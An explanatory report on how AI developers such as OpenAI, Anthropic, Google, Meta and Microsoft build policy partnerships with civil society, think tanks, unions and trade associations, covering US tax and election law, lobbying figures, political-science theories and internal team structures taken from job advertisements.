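# How frontier AI developers build partnerships with civil society and third-party policy organisations

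## Who are the parties, and what counts as a partnership?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose DeepMind division builds the Gemini models; Microsoft; and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. All of them try to influence the laws and rules that governments write for AI. They do this partly by talking to officials themselves and partly by working with organisations they do not own, such as charities, unions, research institutes and business associations. A partnership here means a continuing relationship between a developer and one of these organisations in which both sides give something.

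Google, Microsoft and Meta had lobbyists in Washington and ties to outside groups years before chatbots became a political issue. OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, had to hire lobbyists and form these ties quickly, while legislators were already drafting bills about their products.

### The outside organisations

The broadest term for the developers' partners is "third-party policy organisation", which means any body outside the company and government that tries to shape policy. A large part of this group is civil society organisations, which are non-governmental, non-profit groups that speak for a cause or a community.

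Advocacy groups campaign for a cause. The most important one in the recent history of AI policy is Common Sense Media, a US group that rates films, games and apps for parents and presses for child safety laws. Unions represent workers and answer to dues-paying members. The AFL-CIO is the largest US federation of unions. Think tanks, such as the Brookings Institution in Washington, publish research and proposals for policymakers. Academic centres, such as Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, do similar work inside a university, and their standing depends more on scholarship than on a membership.

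Trade associations are different because companies fund them to lobby on shared interests. One example is TechNet, which represents technology companies in Congress and state capitals. Mixed-membership bodies bring companies and their critics into one standing organisation. The Partnership on AI is the oldest in this field. At the end of 2025, its board included people from Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI as well as Brookings and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

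A coalition is a group of organisations that coordinate their advocacy on a bill, rule or issue. It may have a name and a website without being a legal entity, in which case its members hold the money and bear the legal duties.

### Legal forms in the United States

Most of the publicly documented relationships are American, and US tax and election law determines what each kind of partner can do with a company's money. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a report from Congress's non-partisan Congressional Research Service, explains the main tax categories, which are named after paragraphs of the tax code. The table adds two kinds of committee governed by election law.

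| Form | Who uses it | Lobbying on laws | Candidate elections | Are donors public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) public charity | Many advocacy groups and think tanks | Limited | Forbidden | No; the tax authority sees the names of large donors |
| 501(c)(3) private foundation | Grant-makers with few funders | 20% tax on any spending | Forbidden | Yes, for large donors |
| 501(c)(4) social-welfare group | Campaigning organisations | Unlimited, if it serves the group's purpose | Allowed, but not as the main activity | Generally no |
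| 501(c)(5) | Unions | As for 501(c)(4) | As for 501(c)(4) | Generally no |
| 501(c)(6) | Trade associations | As for 501(c)(4) | As for 501(c)(4) | Generally no |
| Super PAC | Election spenders | Not its function | Unlimited independent spending; no gifts to candidates | Yes, but a donor may be another organisation |
| California ballot measure committee | Campaigns for or against a proposed law | Campaigns on the measure itself | Not its function | Yes |

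The limit on charities covers only lobbying, which for tax purposes means trying to influence legislation, either by contacting legislators or by urging the public to do so. Non-partisan research, testimony that a legislature has requested, and discussion of broad social issues that does not address specific bills generally don't count. A think tank can therefore hold 501(c)(3) status, accept tax-deductible gifts from a developer and publish on AI regulation all year without coming near the limit.

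A charity can choose between two tests for lobbying itself. Under the default test, lobbying may form "no substantial part" of its activities, but "substantial" has no fixed numerical definition. Under the alternative, the charity may spend 20% of its first $500,000 of expenditure on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the third and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million a year. A charity with a budget of $1.5 million could spend $225,000. Spending on appeals to the public has a lower limit, which cannot exceed $250,000. A charity that exceeds either limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and one that normally exceeds a limit by more than half loses its exemption. The numerical test gives charities far more certainty, but Chung cites a 2012 estimate that fewer than 2% of eligible charities had chosen it.

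Donations to a 501(c)(4) are generally not tax-deductible, but the organisation can lobby without limit and take part in elections, so long as electioneering is not its primary activity. No one has defined precisely when electioneering becomes the primary activity. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, proposed clearer rules in 2013 but dropped them after a record number of public comments, and Congress has since used spending laws to bar it from writing new ones. Some organisations use both forms. The ACLU, for example, is a 501(c)(4) with a sister 501(c)(3) foundation, so a donor can support lobbying through the ACLU and litigation and education through the foundation.

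Trade associations have the same freedom to lobby, and an association that does nothing else can still qualify as a 501(c)(6). A company can usually deduct its dues as a business expense, except for the share that pays for lobbying and political activity.

Public charities must give the IRS the names of people and companies that contribute $5,000 or more in a year, but the public version of the filing can leave the names out. Since 2020, groups under 501(c)(4), (5) and (6) have had to report only the amounts, though they must keep the names in their own records in case the IRS asks. A developer can therefore be a major funder of a campaigning group without this appearing in any public tax document, although either side can announce it.

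Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. They date from two court rulings in 2010. Their money goes into independent expenditures, mostly advertising that calls for a candidate's election or defeat and is planned without the candidate's campaign. They must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law, but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that the original source of the money does not always appear. If a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the filing names the 501(c)(4), whose own donors can remain private. Federal contractors may not give to super PACs, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *PACs, Super PACs and More*. This ban matters for any AI company that sells directly to the government. The AI industry began using super PACs in 2025. By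 that October, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* was already discussing how Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by AI investors and executives, and Meta's own super PACs might affect the politics of regulation.

A ballot initiative is a proposed law that goes to the voters if enough of them sign a petition. Tax law treats campaigning for or against one as lobbying, not electioneering, so a 501(c)(3) charity can back an initiative within its lobbying limit, even though it can never endorse a candidate. California state law requires a committee that supports or opposes a measure and raises at least $1 million to report its ten largest contributors, and the California Secretary of State directs voters to these lists online. Routing the money through a non-profit does not necessarily hide its source, because an organisation that puts more than $50,000 into ballot measures within 12 months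 may have to disclose the donors whose funds it used, according to the California Fair Political Practices Commission's *What is a Ballot Measure Committee*. Company money in a California initiative is therefore much easier to trace than the same money given to a 501(c)(4) for general advocacy.

### Where a partnership begins and ends

Companies use the word "partner" freely. In a public policy agenda published in June, OpenAI (2026) applied it to labour organisations that help train workers in AI skills, government bodies working on cybersecurity, election authorities and the communities around its data centres. Some of these are partnerships as defined above, but government bodies don't qualify because they are either the company's customers or the institutions whose decisions it hopes to influence.

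Either side can contribute something other than money. A developer may offer grants, access to its models, technical briefings or staff time. An outside organisation may offer research, knowledge of a community, a channel to its members or public support for a position. The exchange also has to last. Signing the same public letter once does not make two organisations partners, nor does a single donation with nothing further expected on either side. Paying annual dues to a trade association counts, because the company receives representation for as long as it pays.

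The definition excludes direct lobbying, in which a company's government relations staff or a lobbying firm it hires speaks to legislators and officials in the company's name. A super PAC that a company sets up and funds by itself is closer to direct political spending than to partnership, because it involves no independent organisation that could agree or refuse.

Selling products to non-profits, even at a discount, doesn't count as a partnership either. A food bank that subscribes to a chatbot is a customer. The distinction is less clear in practice, partly because the same people may handle both kinds of relationship. An OpenAI job advertisement for a civil society role described a team that also built relationships with organisations "that could benefit from using our tools". A training programme run with a union can likewise serve the union's members, win users and begin a political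 alliance. The useful test is whether the relationship extends to policy.

Finally, the definition excludes contracts with technical evaluators. METR, for example, is a non-profit that measures what developers' AI models can do on their own and reports what it finds. A developer may give an evaluator money or privileged access, and the results may well influence regulators. But the evaluator's job is to assess a model, and the value of its assessment depends on its freedom to reach conclusions the developer doesn't like. If an evaluator also campaigned for a bill with a developer, that part of their relationship would be a partnership.

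### From the Partnership on AI to partnership teams

Organised cooperation of this kind is about a decade old. In September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google and its DeepMind subsidiary, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, which later admitted civil society and academic members. In the summer of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT prompted legislatures to take up AI regulation, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body created to engage with governments. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) noted, however, that the Forum did not plan to lobby. Anthropic first registered to lobby that year.

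The newer companies still had few allies outside the industry. In 2024 OpenAI advertised for an External Affairs Associate to work with civil rights organisations and other civil society groups. The advertisement described OpenAI as a young company "without longstanding, established relationships with civil society" and said the recruit would build a network "from the ground up". These relationships were meant to help inform the company's federal and state policy priorities and its advocacy. The advertisement is better evidence of what OpenAI wanted than of what it then achieved. By 2025 and 2026, however, developers had dedicated partnership teams, and OpenAI's policy agenda of June 2026 declared support for a named campaign, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition.

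Direct lobbying grew over the same years. Anthropic spent at least $50,000 on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $2.11 million and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, a record for each, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Anthropic had spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million in the first half of that year, so their nine-month totals were about $5.6 million and $3.75 million.

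These sums are still modest compared with those of the older companies. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), nearly three times Anthropic's total and nearly four times OpenAI's. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*.

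The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put third-quarter lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at $7.5 million in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, but the companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia reporting under a tax-code definition of lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the lobbying disclosure law. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore be compared with each other, but not exactly with Nvidia's.

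The totals show how much a company spends, but not what it asks for. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that all of the money was on the side of no regulation. POGO noted in the same article that company positions vary and some favour more oversight. The totals also don't measure partnerships. They cover federal lobbying, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures would not include a grant to a think tank, a gift to a super PAC or a contribution to a California ballot committee.

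## What do AI developers want from outside organisations?

Developers already employ lobbyists, so an outside organisation has to offer them something lobbyists can't. The companies have been fairly open about what this is. Executives have explained it to reporters, company policy websites give reasons for supporting outside groups, and job advertisements list what new staff should get from these relationships. The advertisements are the most specific, because applicants need to know what the work involves.

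### Stated aims

Most obviously, AI developers want outside organisations to lend them credibility. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media agreed to back a single California ballot initiative on chatbots and children, after each had proposed its own. In the previous legislative session, OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill that Common Sense Media co-sponsored. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, explained the partnership by saying that Common Sense Media has credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents. He called building this trust "incredibly important for the societal license to be able to operate". KQED added, as Lehane had not, that several plaintiffs were suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT had brought on delusions and, in four cases, had driven people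 to suicide. Many parents would not trust the company on child safety in that situation, but they might trust Common Sense Media. In lobbying, a validator is an outside organisation or person whose support makes a company's position more believable.

Anthropic has the same aim. Its advertisement for a post in Washington, *External Affairs, Director Federal Policy Coalitions*, lists a duty to "leverage external credibility to shape policy debates". Candidates should also know when a third party's credibility will work better than the company's direct advocacy.

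Developers also want reach, both into communities and across party lines. OpenAI's *Engagement and Outreach Lead, Global Affairs* lists groups that the recruit should cultivate, including parent organisations, educators, youth programmes, teen safety organisations, unions and consumer groups. These groups can reach members who have no particular reason to listen to OpenAI. For its coalitions post, Anthropic focused more on ideology, and wanted someone with ties to think tanks and advocacy groups across the spectrum, ideally with deep relationships among conservative organisations. Anthropic's *External Affairs Manager* (2026), for a related post, adds the task of explaining the company's positions in terms that suit a particular community, such as a conservative, progressive or civil rights one.

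The older companies publish lists that show how wide this reach can be. Meta's list of groups it worked with in 2025 includes the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers, and its progressive counterpart, the American Constitution Society, as well as Americans for Tax Reform and the National Network to End Domestic Violence. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* covers the politically engaged groups that received the most from its US policy team in 2025, from Georgia's chamber of commerce to the communications office of the United Church of Christ. Neither list is specific to AI, and both companies state that supporting a group does not mean endorsing its positions.

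Anthropic's coalitions director has to identify which organisations can supply research, testimony or advocacy "that moves specific outcomes". The external affairs manager has to "activate" relationships when a campaign needs them, through testimony, published research, media work and sign-on letters (public letters signed by many organisations). In return, partners can expect briefings on AI, access to technical experts, and chances to write papers or hold events with the company. Anthropic wants to build the relationship before asking for help with a particular bill.

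The external affairs manager is also meant to be a "source of intelligence" who reports shifts in sentiment and new positions within the community. If a civil rights group has doubts about a bill that a developer supports, the developer would rather hear about them while staff are still drafting the bill than at a public hearing.

Some of what developers want is feedback on their products. OpenAI's outreach lead has to set up regular feedback between community partners and the company's policy, safety, product, legal and communications teams. Meta has sought feedback for longer, on its rules for what people may post. It explains on its stakeholder page that it consults civil society groups partly to "flag consequences we might not have considered". These consultations are mostly private, and Meta does not usually name the participants because, it says, people are more candid that way and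 some require confidentiality.

Lehane's phrase "societal license" suggests a broader aim of keeping the public willing to let the industry operate at all. Voters and politicians can withdraw this informal licence, for example by blocking data centres or electing candidates who promise bans. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, similarly warned that the industry would lose "social permission" to use scarce energy unless AI improved people's lives (PC Gamer, *Microsoft CEO warns that we must 'do something useful' with AI*, 2026). In April, as industry leaders faced personal attacks, Lehane said that AI companies needed to do a much better job of talking about the technology (Angelo, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*, 2026). A month later, he suggested in an interview that bad politics could crush the companies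 if they didn't find ways to share the wealth they create, much as Alaska shares its oil and gas revenue with residents (Axios, *Reimagining government + business + AI*, 2026).

Unlike the others, this aim isn't tied to any bill. A training programme with a union may not advance a developer's position on liability, but it may still be worth the money if it makes union members less hostile to AI.

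Outside organisations can also distance a company from unpopular positions, a benefit companies don't advertise. Campaign for Accountability's *The Lobbyist in the Garage* (2018), a watchdog's report on Google, observes that industries have long used trade associations partly to keep their brand names away from such positions. Unlike a validator, which lends its own good name to a company, a trade association can protect the company's name by taking the criticism itself.

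### Bootleggers and Baptists

Social scientists have several explanations of why such alliances might work, and each implies a different choice of partner. The best known comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, who joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed federal regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but many already knew a good deal. He also found that people in the regulated industries did not always oppose costly rules, and some even feared that the reviewers would eliminate those rules.

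In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle argued that businesses often want protection from competition or technological change, and that a carefully designed rule can provide it while appearing to serve only the public. His example was laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws for moral reasons, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut down the legal competition for a day. Regulators are content too, because a simple rule that applies to everyone is easy to enforce and leaves little room for mistakes. Businesses are most successful at getting such rules when they tie them to a serious public concern.

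Applied to AI, the theory predicts that a developer will approach groups that sincerely support, on moral grounds, a rule that would burden its competitors more than itself. Licensing and certification requirements could be such rules. In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government relationships to get through such a process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Critics worry that this would lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence produces policy that serves the industry at the public's expense.

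The right partner may also depend on who is in power. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by an economist who served in several administrations, finds that the moral arguments that succeed can vary dramatically from one administration to the next. If so, developers can be expected to look for partners who make different moral arguments after a change of government. Anthropic's interest in conservative organisations while a Republican held the presidency fits this prediction, although the company's advertisement doesn't give that as the reason.

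The bootleggers in Yandle's story never had to meet the Baptists, so the theory better explains why both would support a rule than why they would form a partnership. An open alliance might hurt the cause by drawing attention to the commercial interest behind it. A rule can also be good even if a company profits from it, just as the Baptists may be right about Sunday drinking even if the bootleggers profit from the ban.

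### Lobbying as a subsidy

A second theory tries to explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. This makes little sense if lobbying is a way of buying votes or changing minds. The evidence for vote buying is also weak. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) cite one careful study in which farm groups' political committees appeared to win votes on the 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by only $180. They remark that this was so little that legislators were practically giving their votes away.

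Hall and Deardorff propose that lobbying is mainly a subsidy. A legislator cares about many issues but has limited staff, time and expertise, so progress on one issue means less progress on others. A lobbyist who supplies policy analysis, political information or labour helps the office do more to advance the legislator's existing preferences, without changing them.

An example shows why lobbyists favour their strongest allies. Suppose an office spends 10 of its 40 weekly staff hours on AI, and a lobbyist provides research that saves it eight hours. Under the model, the office keeps dividing its time in the same proportions, so only two of the eight hours go to AI. An office that spent half its time on AI would put four of the hours into it, so the lobbyist would get twice as much for the same work.

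In practice, though, a legislator's staff have to work with the lobbyist to use the help, which makes it more like a matching grant. If the lobbyist contributes an hour for every hour the office spends on AI, each hour of staff time produces twice as much progress on AI as before, so the office has a reason to shift effort from other issues. Opponents would waste the help or use it against the lobbyist, and lobbyists can't be sure what undecided legislators would do with it. The theory therefore predicts that lobbyists will avoid opponents, seldom approach the undecided and concentrate on committed allies, especially those who can get the most done, such as committee leaders.

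Non-profits matter here because their research is useful even when they have no money or votes to offer. Hall and Deardorff cite Jeffrey Berry's finding that citizen groups have an advantage in credible research and that their reports tend to get more favourable press coverage than those of companies and trade associations. A developer could therefore help a sympathetic legislator by briefing a think tank whose analysis the legislator's staff will use.

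Extending the theory in this way suggests that developers will approach organisations that already share their position, have real research capacity and know the legislators on the relevant committees. The briefings and technical access in Anthropic's advertisements closely resemble subsidies of this kind. They help the partner do more with limited resources, just as the partner's work helps the legislator. But the theory assumes that legislators can tell what a group wants, which Hall and Deardorff think is usually easy because groups commit themselves publicly. The assumption is less safe if a developer hides its role in a partner's work.

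### The unlikely ally

The third theory is that legislators learn about a proposal from who supports it. They expect a technology trade association to endorse a bill that helps technology companies, so its endorsement tells them little. They learn more if a children's group that usually criticises those companies endorses the same bill, because the group had good reason to object and could have done so. Junk (2019) writes in *When Diversity Works* that coalitions between business associations and non-governmental organisations can signal to policymakers that different interests have reached a consensus. Such coalitions are harder to organise and put the partners' reputations at risk. This may help make the signal believable, since a group would hesitate to accept that effort and risk for a proposal it thought was poor.

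AI developers and outside organisations can each offer what the other lacks. *Strange Bedfellows* (2017), a book on American politics, argues that groups representing people on low incomes make up for scarce resources by lobbying with diverse partners. Developers, by contrast, have plenty of money and expertise but lack public trust.

On this theory, a developer should approach its critics, or at least groups that legislators expect to be critical. It should prefer groups with a strong reputation for independence, because legislators would not be surprised by support from a group that always sides with the industry. The theory also suggests that the effect will fade after a group has endorsed several of a company's proposals, or after legislators learn that the company pays the group, because they then have less reason to treat its support as independent evidence.

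OpenAI's approach to Common Sense Media fits this theory best. The subsidy theory would not predict it, because the two organisations had been on opposite sides of a similar bill a few months earlier. The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory might, because the joint initiative would have required companies to identify young users and undergo annual independent safety audits, and a large company can absorb such costs more easily than a small one. OpenAI could therefore have gained an advantage over smaller competitors, but this does not show that it wanted one. OpenAI also had a simpler reason to make a deal, because Common Sense Media had proposed its own ballot measure and an agreement removed that competing campaign. This would have been valuable to OpenAI even if the alliance had persuaded no legislators.

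### Outside knowledge or bought legitimacy?

Read charitably, developers form these partnerships because they need outside knowledge and scrutiny. A company's staff can't know how a chatbot will affect every school, workplace or minority community. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that consumer, privacy and worker organisations raise concerns that policymakers might otherwise overlook, and that independent researchers can assess AI without following market incentives. Developers make some arrangements to hear such criticism, such as OpenAI's feedback duties. In another post, Anthropic sought someone to manage safety testing and research with outside organisations, including the US and British government institutes that evaluate AI models. Technical evaluation is not a partnership in the sense used here, but it shows that the company wants some forms of scrutiny.

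Sceptics think that developers use partnerships to gain legitimacy, deciding what they want first and then finding respected organisations to support it. Anthropic's job advertisements give this view some support. *Policy Partnerships & Convenings Lead, Central Policy* describes a closely tracked portfolio of coalitions and relationships that must be "accountable to Anthropic's policy goals". The external affairs manager must report partners' emerging positions to inform the company's strategy, while the coalitions director starts from Anthropic's policy objectives and finds organisations that can advance them. Neither advertisement lists changing the company's own position among the duties. This evidence is limited, because someone else at Anthropic may have that responsibility, and a company can learn from partners without writing it into a job description.

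Google's history offers stronger evidence for sceptics. Campaign for Accountability alleged that Google had created and financed Engine, a group that speaks for startups. Engine supported several of Google's priorities, such as net neutrality rules and more visas for skilled immigrants, but stayed silent on antitrust and on access to the large companies' platforms. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* examined a Google programme for people early in their policy careers. An invitation connected copyright law and Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what users post, with "social justice objectives in education, access and expression". Tech Transparency Project identified 87 participants, more than half of whom had ties to policy-related organisations. Both investigations come from watchdogs critical of large technology companies, and a shared position does not by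 itself show that Google dictated it. Engine's silence is stronger evidence of Google's influence than its agreement, because antitrust and platform access matter a great deal to startups and Engine would be expected to have views on them.

Developers can easily have mixed motives. OpenAI's outreach lead has to ensure that community input informs "product development, safety practices, and external narratives", a duty that covers both learning from partners and improving the company's story. Researchers might be able to distinguish these motives by studying how companies behave, but not by interviewing executives.

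A developer that wants knowledge will probably consult people before settling its position, and will sometimes change a product or proposal even when that costs it money. If it mainly wants legitimacy, it will tend to arrive with a finished text when a vote is near and concede little beyond wording. A partner list made up entirely of well-known names would also support sceptics who think developers mainly want legitimacy, because small organisations with relevant experience but no influence in Washington can teach a developer about harms but are nearly useless as validators.

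The best evidence is probably how companies treat outside groups after a disagreement. Google's *Transparency* promises to respect the independence of the groups it supports. Google bars trade associations and 501(c)(4) groups from using its money for political expenditures and may end payments if they do, but it gives no similar warning about criticising Google. Both Google and Meta list Access Now, a digital rights group, among the organisations they support or work with. If such a group publicly opposes a bill that one of the companies backs and keeps its funding and access the following year, the charitable reading becomes more plausible. It becomes much less plausible if companies regularly drop their critics, although one would have to rule out ordinary budget cuts.

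Disclosure is harder to interpret. Meta's reason for keeping consultations private is fair, particularly when vulnerable people take part, but it does not apply to the size of a grant. A developer that hides its funding of a group while citing the group's support benefits from the public's mistaken belief that the group is independent. Observers can also compare what a company endorses with its partners to what its lobbyists and trade associations ask for on the same bill. If a company publicly supported child safety audits while paying a trade association to remove them from the bill, it would be hard to explain its partnerships on the issue as a search for outside knowledge.

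## How do developers run this work inside the company?

AI developers publish little about how their policy teams work from day to day, so the most detailed public evidence comes from their job advertisements. These describe which team an applicant would join, whom they would report to and which departments they would have to consult. They show how a company intends to work, but they don't show what its staff do. A company may never fill a post, or may change it after a few months, and advertisements from different dates can describe teams that never existed at the same time. Companies also use advertisements to attract applicants, so they have a reason to make the work sound influential.

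### Anthropic

In early 2025, Anthropic advertised for a Head of External Affairs, who would run the policy function day to day, help define the company's positions and carry out its campaigns. Later advertisements split much of this work among specialists.

| Post | Main responsibility | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
| Policy Partnerships | Choosing and coordinating work with outside groups | $265,000–$295,000 |
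| Policy Partnerships & Convenings Lead | Partnerships and events worldwide, and the staff who run them | $295,000–$345,000 |
| External Affairs Manager | Relationships with one community of policy organisations | $265,000 |
| Director, Federal Policy Coalitions | Coalitions and trade associations in Washington | $265,000–$295,000 |
| Policy Campaign Manager | The campaign plan for one or more policy issues | $295,000 |

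The Policy Partnerships role and the Lead's role are both in Anthropic's Central Policy team. Anthropic considers this team separate from government relations and communications but essential to both. Central Policy builds the systems, materials and programmes that other policy staff use, including those working on federal, state, international and national security policy.

Outside groups also approach the company. A think tank might want a speaker for an event, or a charity might want help with a project. Anthropic's *Policy Partnerships, Public Policy* makes the recruit responsible for deciding which requests to pursue, with a focus on "high-impact collaborations" and the company's priority campaigns. Even a well-informed small organisation may therefore struggle to get a hearing if its concerns don't match any of those campaigns. When the company takes on a project, the recruit coordinates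 the Policy, Legal and Communications teams and prepares documents that explain Anthropic's position.

The Lead, a post from 2026, manages the partnerships and events staff. Anthropic wants someone who can distinguish events that influence policy from those that don't. The Lead also starts programmes in regions where Anthropic has no existing relationships, and can expect to travel about a quarter of the time. The Lead writes playbooks and templates so that regional teams can run partnerships consistently without waiting for the central team.

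Anthropic's External Affairs Manager works more closely with individual groups than its director of federal coalitions does. In February 2026, the company sought a manager who understood how think tanks, universities and advocacy groups raise money and what limits their freedom to act. The manager draws up a strategy for each organisation and introduces its staff to Anthropic's policy experts, lobbyists and senior leaders. The director's job is to get organisations with different interests to act together. Anthropic also expects the director to work with government relations staff on which trade associations to join, and to keep the partners' advocacy in line with the company's own lobbying.

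A different person manages the campaigns. Anthropic's *Policy Campaign Manager* describes the job as "product management for policy outcomes" and says it involves neither lobbying nor developing policy. The manager keeps a single plan that covers lobbying, coalitions, media work, polling, events, appeals to the public and contact with locally influential people. When a trade association or coalition sends its members a draft letter or position paper, the manager collects comments from the relevant Anthropic teams and returns them by the deadline.

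Anthropic also works with civil society outside these political functions, through its *External Policy & Partnerships Manager, Safeguards*, a role that covers the rules on how customers may use Claude. The person hired consults experts in civil society, universities and government while those rules are being developed. They also answer questions from business customers and manage suppliers of safety tools.

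The structure may have changed since Anthropic wrote these advertisements. In August 2026 the company appointed its first chief global affairs officer, Mariano-Florentino Cuellar, who reports to its president, Daniela Amodei (Business Standard, *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*). Until July he led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, so he has worked on the other side of these relationships. Two months later, Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates on AI*, reported that the company also planned to advise candidates in the 2028 presidential election. Advising candidates is direct contact with politicians rather than partnership, but it adds to the work Anthropic's policy staff have to coordinate.

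### OpenAI

OpenAI's Global Affairs division deals with governments, civil society, universities and other institutions around the world. Its US Policy and Partnerships team covers federal, state and local policy. As its name suggests, the team combines policy and partnership work, which Anthropic's advertisements mostly separate.

Recent appointments confirm that one regional leader at OpenAI is responsible for both lobbying and partners, and they are better evidence of this than a job advertisement. Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, reported that Jessica Schumer, who had run Amazon's public policy work in New York, would oversee policy and partnerships across the Northeast. Caulder Harvill-Childs, previously at Meta, would do the same for the Southeast. A third recruit, Thomas MacLellan, would lead state policy on cyber defence. The regional posts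 suit what Lehane calls "reverse federalism", a strategy of getting large states to adopt similar rules that then work as a national standard.

OpenAI's job advertisement *US External Affairs Associate, Global Affairs* (2026) sets out the team's "operating model" for work with civil society. "Co-design" means developing a programme with a partner instead of presenting a finished one. "Local proof" means showing how AI has helped a particular community, which OpenAI contrasts with "abstract persuasion". Trusted validators help their communities understand and benefit from AI. For instance, a public library that used ChatGPT to help residents apply for jobs could provide local proof, and its director could be a validator. According to the advertisement, OpenAI also holds quarterly partner reviews.

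This approach is new. When OpenAI advertised a similar post in 2024, it mainly needed someone to start building relationships. The 2026 recruit has to carry out a "repeatable" process, with maps of relevant organisations, standard information packs and records of what the company has promised to whom. The 2026 advertisement also lists specific concerns, such as deepfakes, child safety, job losses, energy costs, copyright and mental health, while the 2024 one referred generally to emerging technology and its risks.

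Other staff organise this work. According to OpenAI, the outreach lead, who reports to the US Partnerships Lead, runs pilot projects with several partners and turns them into toolkits for other regions. OpenAI's *U.S. State Policy & Partnerships Manager, Global Affairs* (2026) describes a job that involves coordinating about half a dozen parts of the company and guiding policy analyses and talking points through internal approval. OpenAI's *Global Campaigns and Special Projects Manager, Global Affairs* describes a job supporting the vice president of global policy by keeping timelines, stakeholder lists and briefing papers for campaigns in several world regions. OpenAI wants this person to use AI tools for much of the coordination.

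At OpenAI, a separate Product Policy team writes and enforces the rules for using ChatGPT and the company's other services. *Product Policy Research and Advisory Partnerships* gives one recruit responsibility for OpenAI's advisory councils of outside experts and its research projects with universities. The recruit handles the contracts, budgets, confidentiality terms and conflicts of interest, and must also create a process for tracking how outside advice informs the company's decisions.

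### Google, Meta and Microsoft

The older companies tend to put work with outside groups in the same departments as lobbying. Google's 2024 job advertisement for an *External Affairs Manager, Government Affairs and Public Policy* describes the recruit as "part organizer, part advocate, and part policy expert". This person brings outside views into the company, but also tracks the issues on which Google and each organisation agree. Several Google teams want to contact the same groups, so the recruit has to coordinate those teams.

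In another Google job, partnership work overlaps with sales. Google wanted someone to manage partnerships with foreign policy think tanks, prepare executives for meetings with US officials and help promote its AI and cloud products at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

Meta manages these relationships through External Affairs, a team within US Public Policy with a specific focus on civil society (*Public Policy Associate Manager, External Affairs*). Meta's *Public Policy Manager, External Affairs* (2025) lists the recruit's duties as arranging discussions between outside experts and product teams, recording the company's contacts with each group, monitoring each group's public statements, and doing administrative work on budgets and charitable contributions. A single employee may therefore know both what a group has said about Meta and how much it receives from the company,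 and Meta mentions no rule to keep the two separate. This doesn't show that Meta pays groups according to what they say, since the recruit may process payments without choosing who receives them.

Another version of Meta's *Public Policy Manager, External Affairs* includes a programme that supports small businesses while "identifying advocacy opportunities" among them. Meta may later ask a shop owner who joined for the business advice to speak to legislators.

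Meta's AI specialists have their own outside contacts. Meta's *Public Policy Manager, AI Policy* (2026) describes a role that helps write the company's positions and supports its work with universities and civil society organisations. Criticism could therefore reach the people who write the positions without passing through an external affairs team. Meta's *Stakeholder Engagement Manager, Product Policy* describes a role that covers feedback on content rules, including those for material made with generative AI.

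Microsoft combines the most duties in one job. Its *State Government Affairs, Senior Director* (2026) covers lobbying in the eastern states, work with coalitions and cooperation with the sales staff who serve governments and schools. The recruit also builds alliances with think tanks and community leaders, "turning stakeholders into advocates for Microsoft's policy and business goals". The same aim appears in Microsoft's *Government Affairs Director*, a London post, which asks for someone who can position think tanks, academics and others as advocates for the company. OpenAI's language about listening and co-design is much softer, but its staff also have to find useful supporters.

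### An illustrative campaign

The following campaign is invented, but most of its steps match duties listed in Anthropic's or OpenAI's job advertisements. Suppose a developer wants a state legislature to pass a bill requiring AI companies to report serious safety incidents to the attorney general, but its policy staff want a clearer definition of "serious". A committee will hold a hearing on the bill in eight weeks. The campaign manager writes a plan that starts with this policy goal and sets deadlines for the lobbyists, partnership staff and press officers.

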